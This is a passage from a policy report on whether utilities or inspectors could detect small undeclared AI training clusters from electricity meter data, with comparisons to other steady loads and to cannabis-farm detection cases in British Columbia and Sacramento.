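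This error matters less than it seems for detecting a cluster as it switches on. A meter that always reads 1% low still records an increase of 26 kilowatts as 25.7. What matters is how much the readings scatter when the load is steady. Parshall measures the scatter by averaging the readings over successive periods and comparing each period with the one before:

scatter = √(½ × mean of (average in one period − average in the previous period)²)

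To estimate the instruments' own scatter, Parshall used two meters on opposite sides of a substation transformer at Caltech. Both measured the same flow of about 1.2 MVA, so any disagreement had to come from the meters, the transformer or small loads in between. Parshall matched one meter's readings to the other's using a week of data from March 2025, then compared them in another week in March and one in July. The scatter in the difference was 0.11 to 0.26 kVA, and a 26-kilowatt step is at least 100 times as large.

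These were billing-type meters, not protection relays. Parshall found no published measurement of how steady a relay's readings are, and suggests measuring this by recording a relay's readings alongside those of a billing meter.

### Why other loads hide the cluster

At Caltech, the other equipment on the line limited detection much more than the meters did. On a line carrying about one megawatt, ordinary loads changed the total by 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, depending on the averaging period. Most of the largest changes came in the daytime, when they would often hide a cluster's 26 kilowatts.

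Between midnight and 5 a.m. the line was quieter. With averaging periods of about one to two minutes, the scatter fell to between 3.1 and 3.9 kilowatts, and the cluster's step was seven to eight times as large. But about once in five nights, something else on the line produced a step of 18 to 20 kilowatts, which was much closer to the cluster's. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Parshall analyzed a similar recording, steps from other sources reached 26 to 30 kilowatts even at night, so the cluster would not have stood out.

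An energy balance removes much of this background. The investigator subtracts the readings of all the customer meters on a line from the reading at its start:

unexplained load = power entering the line − sum of customer meters − expected losses

Parshall tried this on part of the Caltech network, subtracting the readings for ten buildings and the campus's own generation from the incoming power. The scatter in the remainder was 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt step was five to seven times as large, even during the day. But with readings averaged over one to two minutes, the largest daily change in the remainder was still 19 to 24 kilowatts, which a single 26-kilowatt step would have exceeded only narrowly. These results required counting one meter at 58% of its reading, an adjustment Parshall could not explain. Without it, the remainder swung by about 30 kilowatts in either direction.

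An energy balance finds only load that bypasses the customer meters. If the operator pays for the electricity, the customer readings include the cluster's consumption, and it cancels out of the balance. The method is therefore mainly useful for detecting stolen power and checking that the customer data are complete. Parshall's version also treats any steady unmetered load as part of the losses, so a cluster that was already running when monitoring began would not appear until it stopped or restarted.

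### Detection rates at three levels

Parshall added a simulated 25.6-kilowatt load to real recordings from three Caltech meters to measure how often an upstream instrument would detect a cluster switching on. The recordings were from winter, March and summer 2025. One meter covered a single building, one a section of the campus, and one the main campus supply, which at 5.5 MVA is close to the size of a typical feeder. A program looked for changes in the average load over periods of 2 to 60 minutes. Its sensitive setting raised an alarm at any change larger than the biggest in a week without the cluster, and its strict setting used twice that threshold.

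| Meter | One phase, strict | One phase, sensitive | Three phases, strict | Three phases, sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 252 kVA | 98–100% | 99–100% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Campus section, 1.2 MVA | 98–100% | 99–100% | no better than chance | 18–24%, none in winter |
| Campus supply, 5.5 MVA | 2–46%, none in March | 100%, none in March | no better than chance | no better than chance |

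A cluster on one phase is easier to find because it unbalances the line. The program can compare that phase with the other two, which cancels most of the changes they share. A cluster spread evenly over three phases leaves the balance unchanged, so the program has to detect it against the whole load. Doubling the cluster to 32 chips raised detection on the campus section to 91–99% in March and summer, but the program still could not detect it on the main supply.

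The failure at 5.5 MVA in March happened because some equipment on the campus switched during the week that Parshall used to set the alarm level, which made the level far too high. A utility would face the same problem on thousands of lines.

The rapid rise and fall of power during training is another possible signal. In the jobs Parshall used, this pulse repeated every 10 to 16 seconds and swung by about 2 to 8 kilowatts for 16 chips. When the load was on a single phase, the program found the pulse in every hour at the two smaller meters, and also at the campus supply when it analyzed longer stretches of data. When the load was spread over three phases, it mostly failed to detect the pulse above the building, and at the campus supply it found nothing beyond its usual false alarms.

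False alarms would be a serious burden in national use. On the building's three-phase total, the strict setting gave 0.5 to 2.5 false alarms a week. Even one a week on each American feeder would add up to about 200,000 a week. A large air conditioner or a bank of ovens starting up could trigger one.

Nobody has yet run these tests on a utility feeder with a real cluster. The Caltech meters take readings every second and only a few of them need subtracting, whereas an average feeder of the Canadian utility BC Hydro has about 1,300 customer meters. Utilities usually read such meters every 15 minutes or every hour, and the meters' clocks are not exactly synchronized. Power losses on the feeder also make a cluster harder to detect. A feeder that carries 3 megawatts and loses 3% of it loses 90 kilowatts, more than three times the load of 16 H100s, so even a modest error in the expected losses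 could hide a cluster of that size or be mistaken for one. Parshall proposes comparing one real feeder's customer data with readings from the meter at its start.

The simulated clusters also rely on software readings of the chips' power, plus an assumed constant load for cooling and the rest of the server, so measurements at the wall could differ. Parshall states that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the appendices that describe these experiments. The evidence is enough to show that a billing meter at the building can register a 16-chip cluster, but it gives little support for detecting one from the start of a feeder unless the cluster is on a single phase.

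### Reporting rules and their size limits

Some governments require data centers to report their electricity use, which could give an inspector a list of known sites. The reporting thresholds are set in kilowatts or megawatts for the whole data center, so a small cluster inside a large data center may appear only as part of the total.

A 2024 European Commission regulation requires operators in the European Union to report on data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for about 390 H100s at the full rating of Nvidia's servers. The Irish government's guidance, *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, makes clear that the duty falls on the operator. A draft the Commission published in July 2026 would add public efficiency labels from August 2027. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data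 centres* (2026), the draft keeps the threshold at 500 kilowatts, makes participation voluntary below it, and exempts data centers that support defense and civil protection.

Germany's existing law reaches smaller sites. It applies from 300 kilowatts of connected power, not counting backup connections, according to the data center industry's association (GDA, 2026). That is enough for about 150 H100s, including cooling. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would raise the limit by defining a data center as having at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. cloudmagazin (2026) reported that many smaller sites would no longer be covered, although the responsible federal office planned more random checks.

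The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) noted that the bill had its first reading in the Bundestag in late September. It was still pending a month later, when Burtscher (2026) criticized the plan in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*. Even with the current law's lower limit, less than 1% of German data centers have to meet its efficiency requirements, according to an estimate cited by the campaign group LobbyControl in *Recherche BigTech Lobbying EnEfG*.

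The United States has relied on voluntary surveys. In March 2026, the EIA (2026) announced pilot studies of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking each about at least one data center. On November 27, it proposed an annual survey of data centers of one megawatt or more. About 1,400 respondents would be surveyed, and public comments are due by January 26, 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The one-megawatt threshold refers to design capacity, and the survey would start in 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The outlet also reported that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of the power industry.

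American rules on connecting large loads start at far higher power levels. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to reform their procedures for large loads. Hissom, a utility accountant, describes these loads as users of 20 megawatts and up. The orders set no single national tariff, according to the law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). FERC has also approved a registry for loads of at least 50 megawatts, 商傳媒 reported.

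| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| German efficiency law | In force | 300 kW connected power | 150 |
| EU reporting duty | In force | 500 kW installed IT power | 390 |
| German amendment | Pending in late October | 500 kW installed IT power | 390 |
| EIA annual survey | Proposed | 1 MW design capacity | 490 or 780 |
| FERC orders | Issued | 20 MW | 10,000 |
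| Large-load registry | Approved | 50 MW | 25,000 |

The conversions use the servers' full rating and add 60% for cooling where the limit applies to the whole site. For the EIA survey, the lower number applies if design capacity includes cooling, and the higher number applies if it does not.

Clusters of 16 and 100 H100s fall below every limit. A cluster of 600 exceeds the European limits, but its operator would probably have to report it in the American survey only if design capacity includes cooling. Newer chips allow more computing below the limits, which are based on power. Two Vera Rubin racks have about 454 kilowatts of IT power, just under the EU limit, but provide about 580 H100-equivalents by the draft treaty's definition, 36 times the size at which the treaty would require a declaration.

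### Who holds the data

The local utility holds the readings from customer meters and feeder instruments, and the regional grid operator holds those from the transmission network. A national inspector can ask for both under domestic law. Parshall notes that reading customer meters raises privacy concerns in some countries, but that American courts protect the privacy of businesses less strongly than that of households, so an administrative warrant may be enough.

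A foreign inspector has no such power. Measurements another country can make without permission, such as of electricity flowing across a shared border, are far too coarse to reveal a small cluster. On a national grid carrying 50 gigawatts, a one-megawatt cluster is 0.002% of the load. Useful measurements require access to feeders or customer meters, which the host state controls.

This is one reason Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs some participation from the countries being monitored. They also prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers. They assume the likely violator is a well-resourced government, which may control the utility that supplies the data. Parshall, by contrast, assumes the investigator can trust the readings.

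An agreement could let inspectors place their own instruments at substations, or at least compare records from several levels of the grid. The power entering a feeder should equal its customers' recorded consumption plus losses, so unrecorded load would leave a discrepancy. But on a typical feeder at peak, the two totals would otherwise have to agree to within 0.4% for the discrepancy from 16 H100s to stand out.

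## The cluster's load beside offices, cold stores, crypto mines and small data centers

A meter at the building can measure even a 16-chip cluster accurately, but the utility gets only a record of kilowatts over time. Whether that record helps an inspector depends on how many other customers have similar ones. Useful measures for comparing customers are average load, load factor, changes in load over the day and the year, and power per square meter. All of these come from the meter alone except power per square meter, which also requires the building's floor area. An inspector can estimate that area from maps or property records.

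### How much office space uses the same electricity

Sixteen H100s that average 26 kilowatts with cooling use about 228,000 kilowatt-hours a year. According to EIA's *Table E6. Electricity consumption intensities*, American commercial buildings used an average of 12.6 kilowatt-hours per square foot in 2018. The equivalent floor area is therefore:

228,000 ÷ 12.6 = 18,100 square feet, or about 1,700 square meters

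A hundred H100s, at 160 kilowatts, use 1.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as 10,300 square meters of floor space at the national average. EIA's *Table C15. Electricity consumption and conditional energy intensity* (2022) gives a range of 10.1 to 14.2 kilowatt-hours per square foot across regions and climates. At those rates, 16 chips use as much electricity as 1,500 to 2,100 square meters, and 100 chips use as much as 9,200 to 12,900.

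These averages cover every kind of commercial building, but measurements from one office give nearly the same result. *An End-to-end Building Load Forecasting Framework with Patch-based Information Fusion Network* (2026) includes a year of hourly readings from an office at Arizona State University. The 23,392-square-foot office drew an average of 31 kilowatts in 2017, or 11.8 kilowatt-hours per square foot over the year. At that rate, 16 H100s use as much electricity in a year as 1,800 square meters of offices, which could be a two-story building, and 100 H100s use as much as 11,100 square meters.

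An office's peak load is much further above its average than a cluster's. The Arizona office reached 85 kilowatts in its busiest hour, so its load factor was 0.37. A similar office averaging 26 kilowatts would peak at about 70, while a cluster with the same average might peak at 28. Utilities often bill business customers for their peak demand as well as their energy, so an inspector could calculate the load factor from monthly bills.

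Power per square meter differs even more if only the cluster's rack space is counted. The average American commercial building uses about 15 watts per square meter around the clock, while a cluster uses about 8,000 watts per square meter of rack space, roughly 500 times as much. But the inspector usually knows only the area of the whole building. If the owner puts 16 H100s in an otherwise empty building of 2,000 square meters, the average is 13 watts per square meter, which is normal for an office but might look high for a warehouse. Building Design+Construction's *U.S. commercial buildings decreased energy use intensity from 2012 to 2018* lists warehouses among the least energy-intensive building types, and hospitals, food shops and restaurants among the most.

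### Buildings that run day and night

An office is easy to tell apart from a cluster because it empties every evening. Buildings that people use at night have somewhat flatter loads, but occupancy alone does not make a load flat. A dormitory at University College London, included in the same forecasting paper, also averaged 31 kilowatts but peaked at 68, for a load factor of 0.46.

Supermarkets come closer because their freezers and chilled cabinets run all night. Lights, ovens and customers opening cabinet doors add to the load during the day, and the compressors work harder in summer. Hospitals use a lot of power at night too, but their operating rooms, scanners and kitchens are busiest in the daytime. Most hospitals also use much more power than a cluster of 100 chips.

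A cold store uses electricity mostly for refrigeration, so its load can look flat from one day to the next, but it varies more over the year. Heat leaks through the walls in proportion to the temperature difference, so a store kept at −20°C gains 2.5 times as much heat this way when it is 30°C outside as when it is 0°C. Arriving goods and open doors add heat in every season, which reduces the contrast. In a cluster, the servers give off the same heat all year and only the cooling overhead changes. Even if that overhead rose from 30% of the server load in winter to 110% in summer, which is the full range assumed across different sites, the total load would grow by a factor of only 1.6. A full year of readings could therefore distinguish some cold stores from clusters.

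Telephone exchanges are harder to distinguish from a cluster. Their switching equipment draws nearly constant power however many people are calling, and the building needs cooling all year. An old exchange may have few staff and few windows, so even looking at it from the street would not identify it. Small data centers are harder still, since they contain the same kind of equipment as a cluster, except for the accelerators. When a server room is inside an office, the meter records its load together with the rest of the building's.

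In the table below, the office and dormitory figures come from meters, and the cluster figures come from the calculations and simulations described earlier. The other rows are rough estimates based on how such sites usually run, and their load factors could easily be off by 0.1.

| Load | Average load | Load factor | Daily and seasonal shape | Average watts per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, training | 26 kW | about 0.9 or more | Nearly flat, higher in hot weather | 8,000 (racks only) |
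| 100 H100s, training | 160 kW | about 0.9 or more | Nearly flat, higher in hot weather | 8,000 (racks only) |
| 100 H100s, serving the public | 80 kW | 0.5 | Higher by day, lower at weekends | 4,000 (racks only) |
| Office, Arizona | 31 kW | 0.37 | High in working hours | 14 |
| Dormitory, London | 31 kW | 0.46 | Follows residents' hours and terms | 5 |
| Supermarket | 100–300 kW | 0.6–0.75 | High all night, higher when open and in summer | 50–70 |
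| Cold store | 50 kW to over 1 MW | 0.6–0.8 | Runs all night, highest in summer | 20–40 |
| Hospital | 500 kW to several MW | 0.6–0.7 | High all night, higher by day and in summer | 30–40 |
| Telephone exchange | 20 kW to several hundred kW | 0.85–0.95 | Nearly flat | 100–500 |
| Small data center | 100 kW to 1 MW | 0.8–0.95 | Nearly flat | 500–2,000 |
| Crypto mine | tens of kW to hundreds of MW | 0.9 or more, lower if it stops at high prices | Flat, with sudden stops | 5,000 or more (racks only) |

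The load factor distinguishes a training cluster from offices, dormitories and probably most supermarkets and hospitals, but not from an exchange, a small data center or a crypto mine.

### How crypto mines differ

A crypto mine contains hundreds or thousands of identical machines that guess at a numerical puzzle and earn cryptocurrency when a guess is correct. According to figures Parshall collected from Iran and Russia, a mining machine draws 3.3 to 3.6 kilowatts, so about 45 of them would draw as much power as 100 H100s and their cooling.

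Mines differ from AI clusters mainly in how readily they stop. Each guess a mining machine makes is independent of the last, so it loses almost no work when it loses power. A training job has to save its progress before stopping, then reload it and restart on every chip. The larger reason is that an AI cluster's chips cost much more than its electricity. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, or $14 an hour spread over four years, while their electricity costs $2.60 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the computing is worth at least what the chips cost, stopping would save money only if the power price exceeded 55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

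For a crypto mine, by contrast, power costs more than equipment. A machine that costs perhaps $3,000 and draws 3.5 kilowatts works out to 9 cents an hour for the equipment and 35 cents for power. Its owner should switch it off whenever a kilowatt-hour costs more than the cryptocurrency it produces, which may happen at prices not far above normal. During a heat wave, wholesale prices in some American markets can exceed $1 per kilowatt-hour for a few hours. A mine that pays those prices would save money by stopping within minutes and starting again in the evening.

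An inspector could compare a suspected mine's load with published records of electricity prices. If the load dropped to almost nothing in the most expensive hours of the year, the site would more likely be a mine than a training cluster. A flat load would not rule out a mine, because a small mine on an ordinary business tariff pays the same price at every hour, so its load can stay flat all year.

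Shutting down when electricity prices are high does not always lower a crypto mine's load factor enough to distinguish it from a cluster. A mine that stops for four hours on each of 22 weekdays is off for 88 of the month's 720 hours, which gives a load factor of about 0.88. If it stops for four hours on only the five hottest days, the load factor is 0.97, and its load looks as flat as a cluster's unless the inspector examines the individual hours.

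### How many similar loads there are

Parshall estimated from the 2018 federal survey of commercial buildings that 943,000 of them (standard error 39,000), or 16% of the country's 5.9 million, had an average load above 25 kilowatts. About 8,000 averaged more than one megawatt.

The number of customer accounts is higher because it includes factories and some buildings have several tenants with their own meters. Parshall estimates that 1.22 million accounts have an average load at least as large as a 16-chip cluster's. That estimate still leaves out meters that don't belong to a building, such as those at pumping stations, some of which also run day and night.

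*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), the usual source for data center numbers, estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts (70% confidence interval). It estimates that only about 540 are above 10 megawatts, so roughly 95% or more of the total are between 0.1 and 10 megawatts.

This estimate is rough because the available counts disagree. One market database listed just under 5,000 data centers. Two others listed about 2,200 and more than 8,500 colocation sites, where many customers rent space for their own servers. If colocation accounts for 40% of all data centers, those two counts imply totals of 5,500 and 21,250. Pilz and Heim expect such estimates to miss many data centers in China and many small ones that companies run for themselves. They also note that people use "data center" for anything from one room with a dozen servers to a giant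 campus.

The number of data centers depends heavily on the definition. The federal survey's figure of 116,000 American buildings with some kind of data center is about 4 to 12 times the worldwide estimate. If both figures are right, most of the rooms in the survey use less than 0.1 megawatts, though many could still use as much power as a 16-chip cluster does.

Newer counts do little to fill the gap, because Cleanview's list and the EIA's proposed survey mostly cover larger sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* explains that some analysts count only data centers that occupy whole buildings. Colocation sites and those of the largest operators held 74% of American servers in 2023, so about a quarter were elsewhere. The EIA estimates that servers used 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. If the servers elsewhere used a proportional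 share, they accounted for nearly 2% of the sector's electricity. Their real share is probably smaller, because the machines that use the most power are in the largest sites.

The federal count of crypto mines has the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American mines that the EIA identified, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, nearly 470 times the load of 100 H100s, and the largest reach 500 megawatts. Mines with a few dozen machines are the ones an inspector could mistake for a small cluster, but their number is unknown.

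### Whether a flat load gives a cluster away

The two papers that examine most closely whether a small cluster's load can be told apart from others seem to contradict each other. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that a 100-kilowatt facility has no power signature that distinguishes it from ordinary customers. In November, Parshall concluded that a separately metered cluster of only 16 chips, drawing about a quarter as much power, is easy to detect.

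Part of the disagreement is about the inspector's goal. Koopmanschap and Barten want to identify a cluster, which requires a signature that separates it from every other steady load. Parshall wants a shortlist for visits, so the cluster only has to stand out from most businesses. Both could be right if steady loads are rare among businesses but common enough to leave a long shortlist, so the dispute depends on how many such loads there are.

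Koopmanschap and Barten name data centers, crypto mines, telephone exchanges, factories that run continuously, and commercial buildings with a lot of refrigeration as loads that vary little over the day. The list is reasonable, but they include no meter readings to show how steady these loads are. They also say the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations, but the federal table they cite lists buildings by size and does not count steady loads.

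That number is almost certainly too high for a load of 100 kilowatts. Only 943,000 commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, whatever their load factor. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites, including factories, average more than 128 kilowatts. Customers with a flat load of 100 kilowatts must therefore be a small part of a group of a few hundred thousand.

Parshall uses meter readings from a public collection of buildings and takes the median monthly load factor for each building that averaged at least 50 kilowatts. Only 6 of 796 buildings (0.8%) had a median above 0.9, while 32 (4%) had a load factor above 0.9 in at least one month.

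If the first percentage applied to all 943,000 buildings above 25 kilowatts, about 7,000 would have loads as flat as Parshall expects a cluster's to be. That estimate rests on only six buildings, and chance alone would allow a true share anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.6%, or 2,600 to 15,000 buildings. The sample also starts at 50 kilowatts, nearly twice the load of a 16-chip cluster. Several hundred thousand of the 943,000 buildings probably fall between 25 and 50 kilowatts, and the test provides no direct evidence about them.

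### What the building samples leave out

A larger problem is which buildings are in the collection. Miller, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2020), in *The Building Data Genome Project 2*, describe how they gathered hourly readings from 1,636 buildings at 19 sites in North America and Europe. They took whatever data they could find online or persuade building managers to share:

| Source of the readings | Buildings |
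|---|---|
| Nine named universities | 812 |
| City buildings in Washington, Cardiff and Ottawa | 467 |
| The UK Parliament and a London hospital | 16 |
| Five anonymous sites | 341 |

None of the named sites belongs to a supermarket chain, a cold-storage company, a telephone company or a data center operator. The anonymous sites may not add much variety, because most of the collection was first used in a forecasting contest, and *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports that 73% of the contest's buildings were on university campuses. The rest were city and healthcare buildings.

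Some buildings that resemble a cluster may be in the collection anyway. Universities have machine rooms and laboratories that run all night, and a few of the six flat buildings could be of this kind. Miller and colleagues sort buildings into categories and subcategories, but their text gives no count by subcategory. Industry is nearly absent, as Parshall found only six industrial meters. Parshall also describes the collection as a convenience sample rather than a random selection of American buildings.

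Many campuses chill water in a central plant and pipe it to their buildings, and the collection records this chilled water on separate meters. Such a building's electricity readings omit most of its cooling, so its load looks flatter than that of an ordinary building with its own chiller. The sample could therefore contain too many offices and classrooms with flat loads, as well as too few cold stores and exchanges. These biases work in opposite directions, but the missing building types probably matter more, because a steady load is normal for them.

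Parshall's other source is ComStock, a computer model of American commercial buildings funded by the US Department of Energy. Its simulated buildings that average 50 kilowatts or more represent about 492,000 buildings nationwide. Fewer than eight of those, or 0.002%, passed the test. This result mostly reflects how the model works, so it is not much stronger evidence than the six in 796.

The simulated buildings follow standard schedules of opening hours, lighting and equipment use. Parshall concedes that this makes their loads too uneven. Their median annual load factor is 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the measured buildings. A model that gives nearly every building a daily schedule will produce almost no flat loads, whether or not real buildings have them.

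The model also omits the most relevant buildings. ComStock's *Building Type Crosswalks* lists its 14 original types, which include hospitals, hotels, offices, schools, restaurants and warehouses, but not data centers, telephone exchanges or refrigerated warehouses. The developers added grocery stores in the release that Parshall used. According to ComStock, the model represents 63% of the country's commercial floor area, and the missing part includes colleges and the federal survey's "other" category.

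The closest matches fall under "Other". Parshall thought standalone data centers were most likely to be there but had not confirmed this. EIA's *Building Type Definitions*, in the version online in 2016, confirms it and lists both "telephone switching" and "data center or server farm" under "Other". Refrigerated warehouses come under warehouses. The count of 943,000 can therefore include all three, but the survey records only yearly electricity use, so it cannot show which buildings have flat loads.

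Parshall's evidence on load factor covers hospitals and many campus buildings. It includes no known cold stores or telephone exchanges, and any data centers were included by chance. The 0.8% figure is a fair estimate for universities and city governments but probably too low for American businesses as a whole.

### How far the missing buildings change the result

Parshall's main point would hold even if the shortlist were several times longer. Suppose the samples missed 20,000 buildings with flat loads, a hypothetical number that might cover exchanges, cold stores and small data centers. The total would rise from about 7,000 to 27,000, which is still less than 3% of the 943,000 buildings with a large enough load. A search by load factor would still rule out almost all offices, shops and schools. The looser test, at 4%, gives a similar total, about 38,000.

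But the buildings left on the list would be the ones Koopmanschap and Barten had in mind. A cluster of 16 H100s would be one steady 26-kilowatt load among thousands, and a longer record from the same meter would not necessarily distinguish it from the others. Their conclusion on this point holds at both 26 and 100 kilowatts.

There is also some doubt about whether a real cluster would pass the test. Parshall treats its load as constant. In a cluster of 16 H100s, the servers draw about 16 kilowatts steadily and the cooling averages 9.6. For the load factor to stay above 0.9, the total must not exceed 28.4 kilowatts at any time in the month:

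25.6 ÷ 0.9 = 28.4 kilowatts, which leaves 12.4 for cooling

Cooling can therefore rise only about 30% above its monthly average before the cluster fails the test. An air conditioner might exceed that on a hot afternoon in a month with cool nights. Downtime also lowers the load factor. A cluster that is off for three days in a 30-day month has a load factor of 0.9 even if its load is otherwise flat. Taking the median month makes the test less sensitive to a single bad month, but a cluster that regularly pauses between jobs could still fail.

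Clusters that answer requests from the public would fail the load-factor test much more often, since none of the simulated sites described earlier had a load factor above 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would catch only the busiest of these sites and would add more supermarkets, cold stores and hospitals to the shortlist. Parshall's result therefore applies only to separately metered clusters that train models nearly all the time. It does not apply to hosted clusters.

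Counting the steady loads in a real utility's records would do more to settle the disagreement than sampling more campuses. Such a count is feasible, because a similar analysis has been done at scale. *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) describes a project that sorted about 490,000 non-residential meters by the shape of their load to improve grid-planning models. The project used 12 weeks of 15-minute readings from each meter. A program divided the meters into 100 groups with similar patterns, and analysts checked the large groups by comparing randomly chosen members with the group's average.

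An inspector with the same data could count the meters above any load factor and then look up what kind of customer each one serves. The utility's labels would not be enough for the second step. According to the same paper, a utility traditionally assigns a customer category when it first sets up a premises and may not update it when the customer changes. A building listed as a telephone exchange may have had a different tenant for years.

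## How utilities and police have found hidden loads of the same size

Utilities and police already search power data for hidden loads, mostly indoor cannabis farms and unlicensed crypto mines, which typically draw between a few kilowatts and a few hundred. A small AI cluster falls in the same range, so these searches are the closest thing to a field test of finding one. Parshall lists cases from nine countries, in an appendix that Claude wrote from public sources, and takes them as evidence that utilities can already find loads smaller than a 16-chip cluster. The cases support this, but in most of them something other than the size of the load revealed the site.

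### Stolen power in British Columbia

By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro, an average load of 97 megawatts. That was up from an estimated 500 gigawatt-hours in 2006. BC Hydro blamed the increase on a provincial law that let towns obtain lists of homes with high consumption. If that is right, checking metered consumption led many growers to tap the supply line before it reached the meter.

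Police files suggest that a typical farm with stolen power had about 36 lamps of 1,000 watts each, which ran for 12 or 18 hours a day. Parshall estimates that the lighting averaged 20 to 32 kilowatts per site, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 farms. With fans, dehumidifiers and cooling included, an American model of cannabis farms puts the whole site at 58 to 83 kilowatts, which would imply only 1,200 to 1,700 farms. One farm therefore drew about as much power as a cluster of 16 to 50 H100s.

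BC Hydro responded with smart meters for its customers and an energy balance, which compares the power entering a line with the total recorded by the customer meters on it. The utility used 9,116 measurement points for 1,482 feeders, or about six per feeder. When a section of line showed a gap between the two amounts, field crews searched for the exact site. BC Hydro expected theft to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours or less in fiscal year 2016, about 79% below the peak. In its final report to the regulator, it reported a reduction of 80%, against a target of 75%, according to the Invermere Valley Echo.

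The energy balance explains little of the early part of this decline. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro began connecting the grid instruments to its theft analysis only in October 2014 and introduced balancing across feeders in fiscal 2016. Until then it relied on data from customer meters and transformers. Parshall found no public filing that gives the smallest gap the balance could detect. In early pilots covering 800 homes, the utility found 22 thefts but did not report their size. The case is good evidence that a utility can find farms of this size by combining all its methods, but not that it can find a 26-kilowatt load using only measurements from the start of a feeder.

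BC Hydro estimated all these totals itself. Adrian Dix, an opposition politician, accused the utility of inventing them to justify the cost of the meters, which it denied. The software's accuracy in the field is also uncertain. Its supplier claimed that more than 80% of the leads BC Hydro followed up revealed theft, unmetered consumption or errors in the utility's data. Because that figure includes data errors, the share that revealed theft was lower.

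BC Hydro also knew of many suspected farms that paid their bills. The Tyee (2018) reported that these farms used about C$50 million worth of electricity a year and that the utility did not volunteer their names to the police. At the C$124 per megawatt-hour that BC Hydro used to value stolen power, this is about 400 gigawatt-hours, enough for the lighting in 1,400 to 2,300 farms. A news blog, Canada Breaking News (2016), reported that inspectors looked at 1,103 farms in fiscal 2016 and found that only 2% were not paying. A utility may therefore be able to identify suspicious customers who pay, but it has no commercial reason to pursue them.

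### Sacramento's lists of high users

In Sacramento, California, police used data from customer meters, so they could also find growers who paid for their power. From 2014 they asked the public utility, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), for lists of customers in certain zip codes who used more than a set amount of electricity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later sued over the practice, and its *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) includes a log of the requests. In June 2016, SMUD sent police lists with 222 addresses it had labeled "growing" and many others crossed out. One list from April 2018 had 403 addresses in a single zip code.

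The threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, or from an average load of 9.6 kilowatts to 3.8. According to the City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), police lowered it because growers had more efficient equipment. An inspector would face the same problem with newer AI chips, which provide more computing per kilowatt. But a lower threshold flags more innocent customers. According to EFF, SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. One analyst had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours at home the month before.

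SMUD used a second filter to shorten its lists of high users. Growers usually light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12, so SMUD looked for either pattern. In October 2023 this reduced a list of 4,800 customers to four. The next three requests produced lists of nine, six and nine customers. The number of farms the filter missed among the other 4,796 customers is unknown.

The city's main evidence of accuracy is its claim that 97% of 575 search warrants that started from SMUD's data between 2018 and 2023 led police to an illegal farm. But it cites the same expert report to say that "nearly 97%" of cannabis investigations began with SMUD's data, so it may have confused the two figures.

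Even if the number is right, it measures the accuracy of the warrants, not the lists. Police chose which addresses to investigate, and under the more recent procedure they usually sent a warning letter to customers who used less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours a month. EFF counts more than 33,000 tips from SMUD to police, 57 times the number of warrants. This ratio does not give a false alarm rate either, because the tips cover a longer period than the warrants, went to several police forces, and may include some homes more than once.

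Police relied heavily on electricity data in the cases that reached a judge. CapRadio, a local public radio station, reviewed more than 40 warrant applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that police often did little surveillance before applying. Officers cited weak signs of a farm, such as metal bars on front windows, and one officer cited the absence of bars.

Prejudice also influenced the selection of homes. EFF quotes a SMUD analyst who considered a home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", where "4k" meant 4,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Reason cites a newspaper's finding that 86% of the penalties from 2017 to 2019 went to Asians, who were 18% of residents. The number of farms found is therefore an imperfect measure of how well meter data could identify them without an analyst's guesses.

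Some of the people on the lists had done nothing wrong. One of the residents who sued, an immigrant from Vietnam, used a lot of electricity because of a spinal injury. Sheriff's deputies came to his home after a tip from SMUD, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search.

### The ruling on power data

In January 2026 the plaintiffs won part of their case. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop giving police customer data by zip code unless there is an "ongoing investigation", the condition set by a California privacy statute. The city had argued that its continuing search for farms met this condition. According to EFF, the court held that regular requests for whole zip codes, without evidence of a particular crime, were not an investigation. The court rejected a separate claim that the program violated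 the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

The ruling applies a California statute to lists of homes, so it does not determine what an inspector could do with business meters elsewhere. But a search for undeclared clusters would start similarly, with a request for a list of all customers above a certain load, without suspicion of any particular one. A country that joined an agreement might need a new law to permit such requests.

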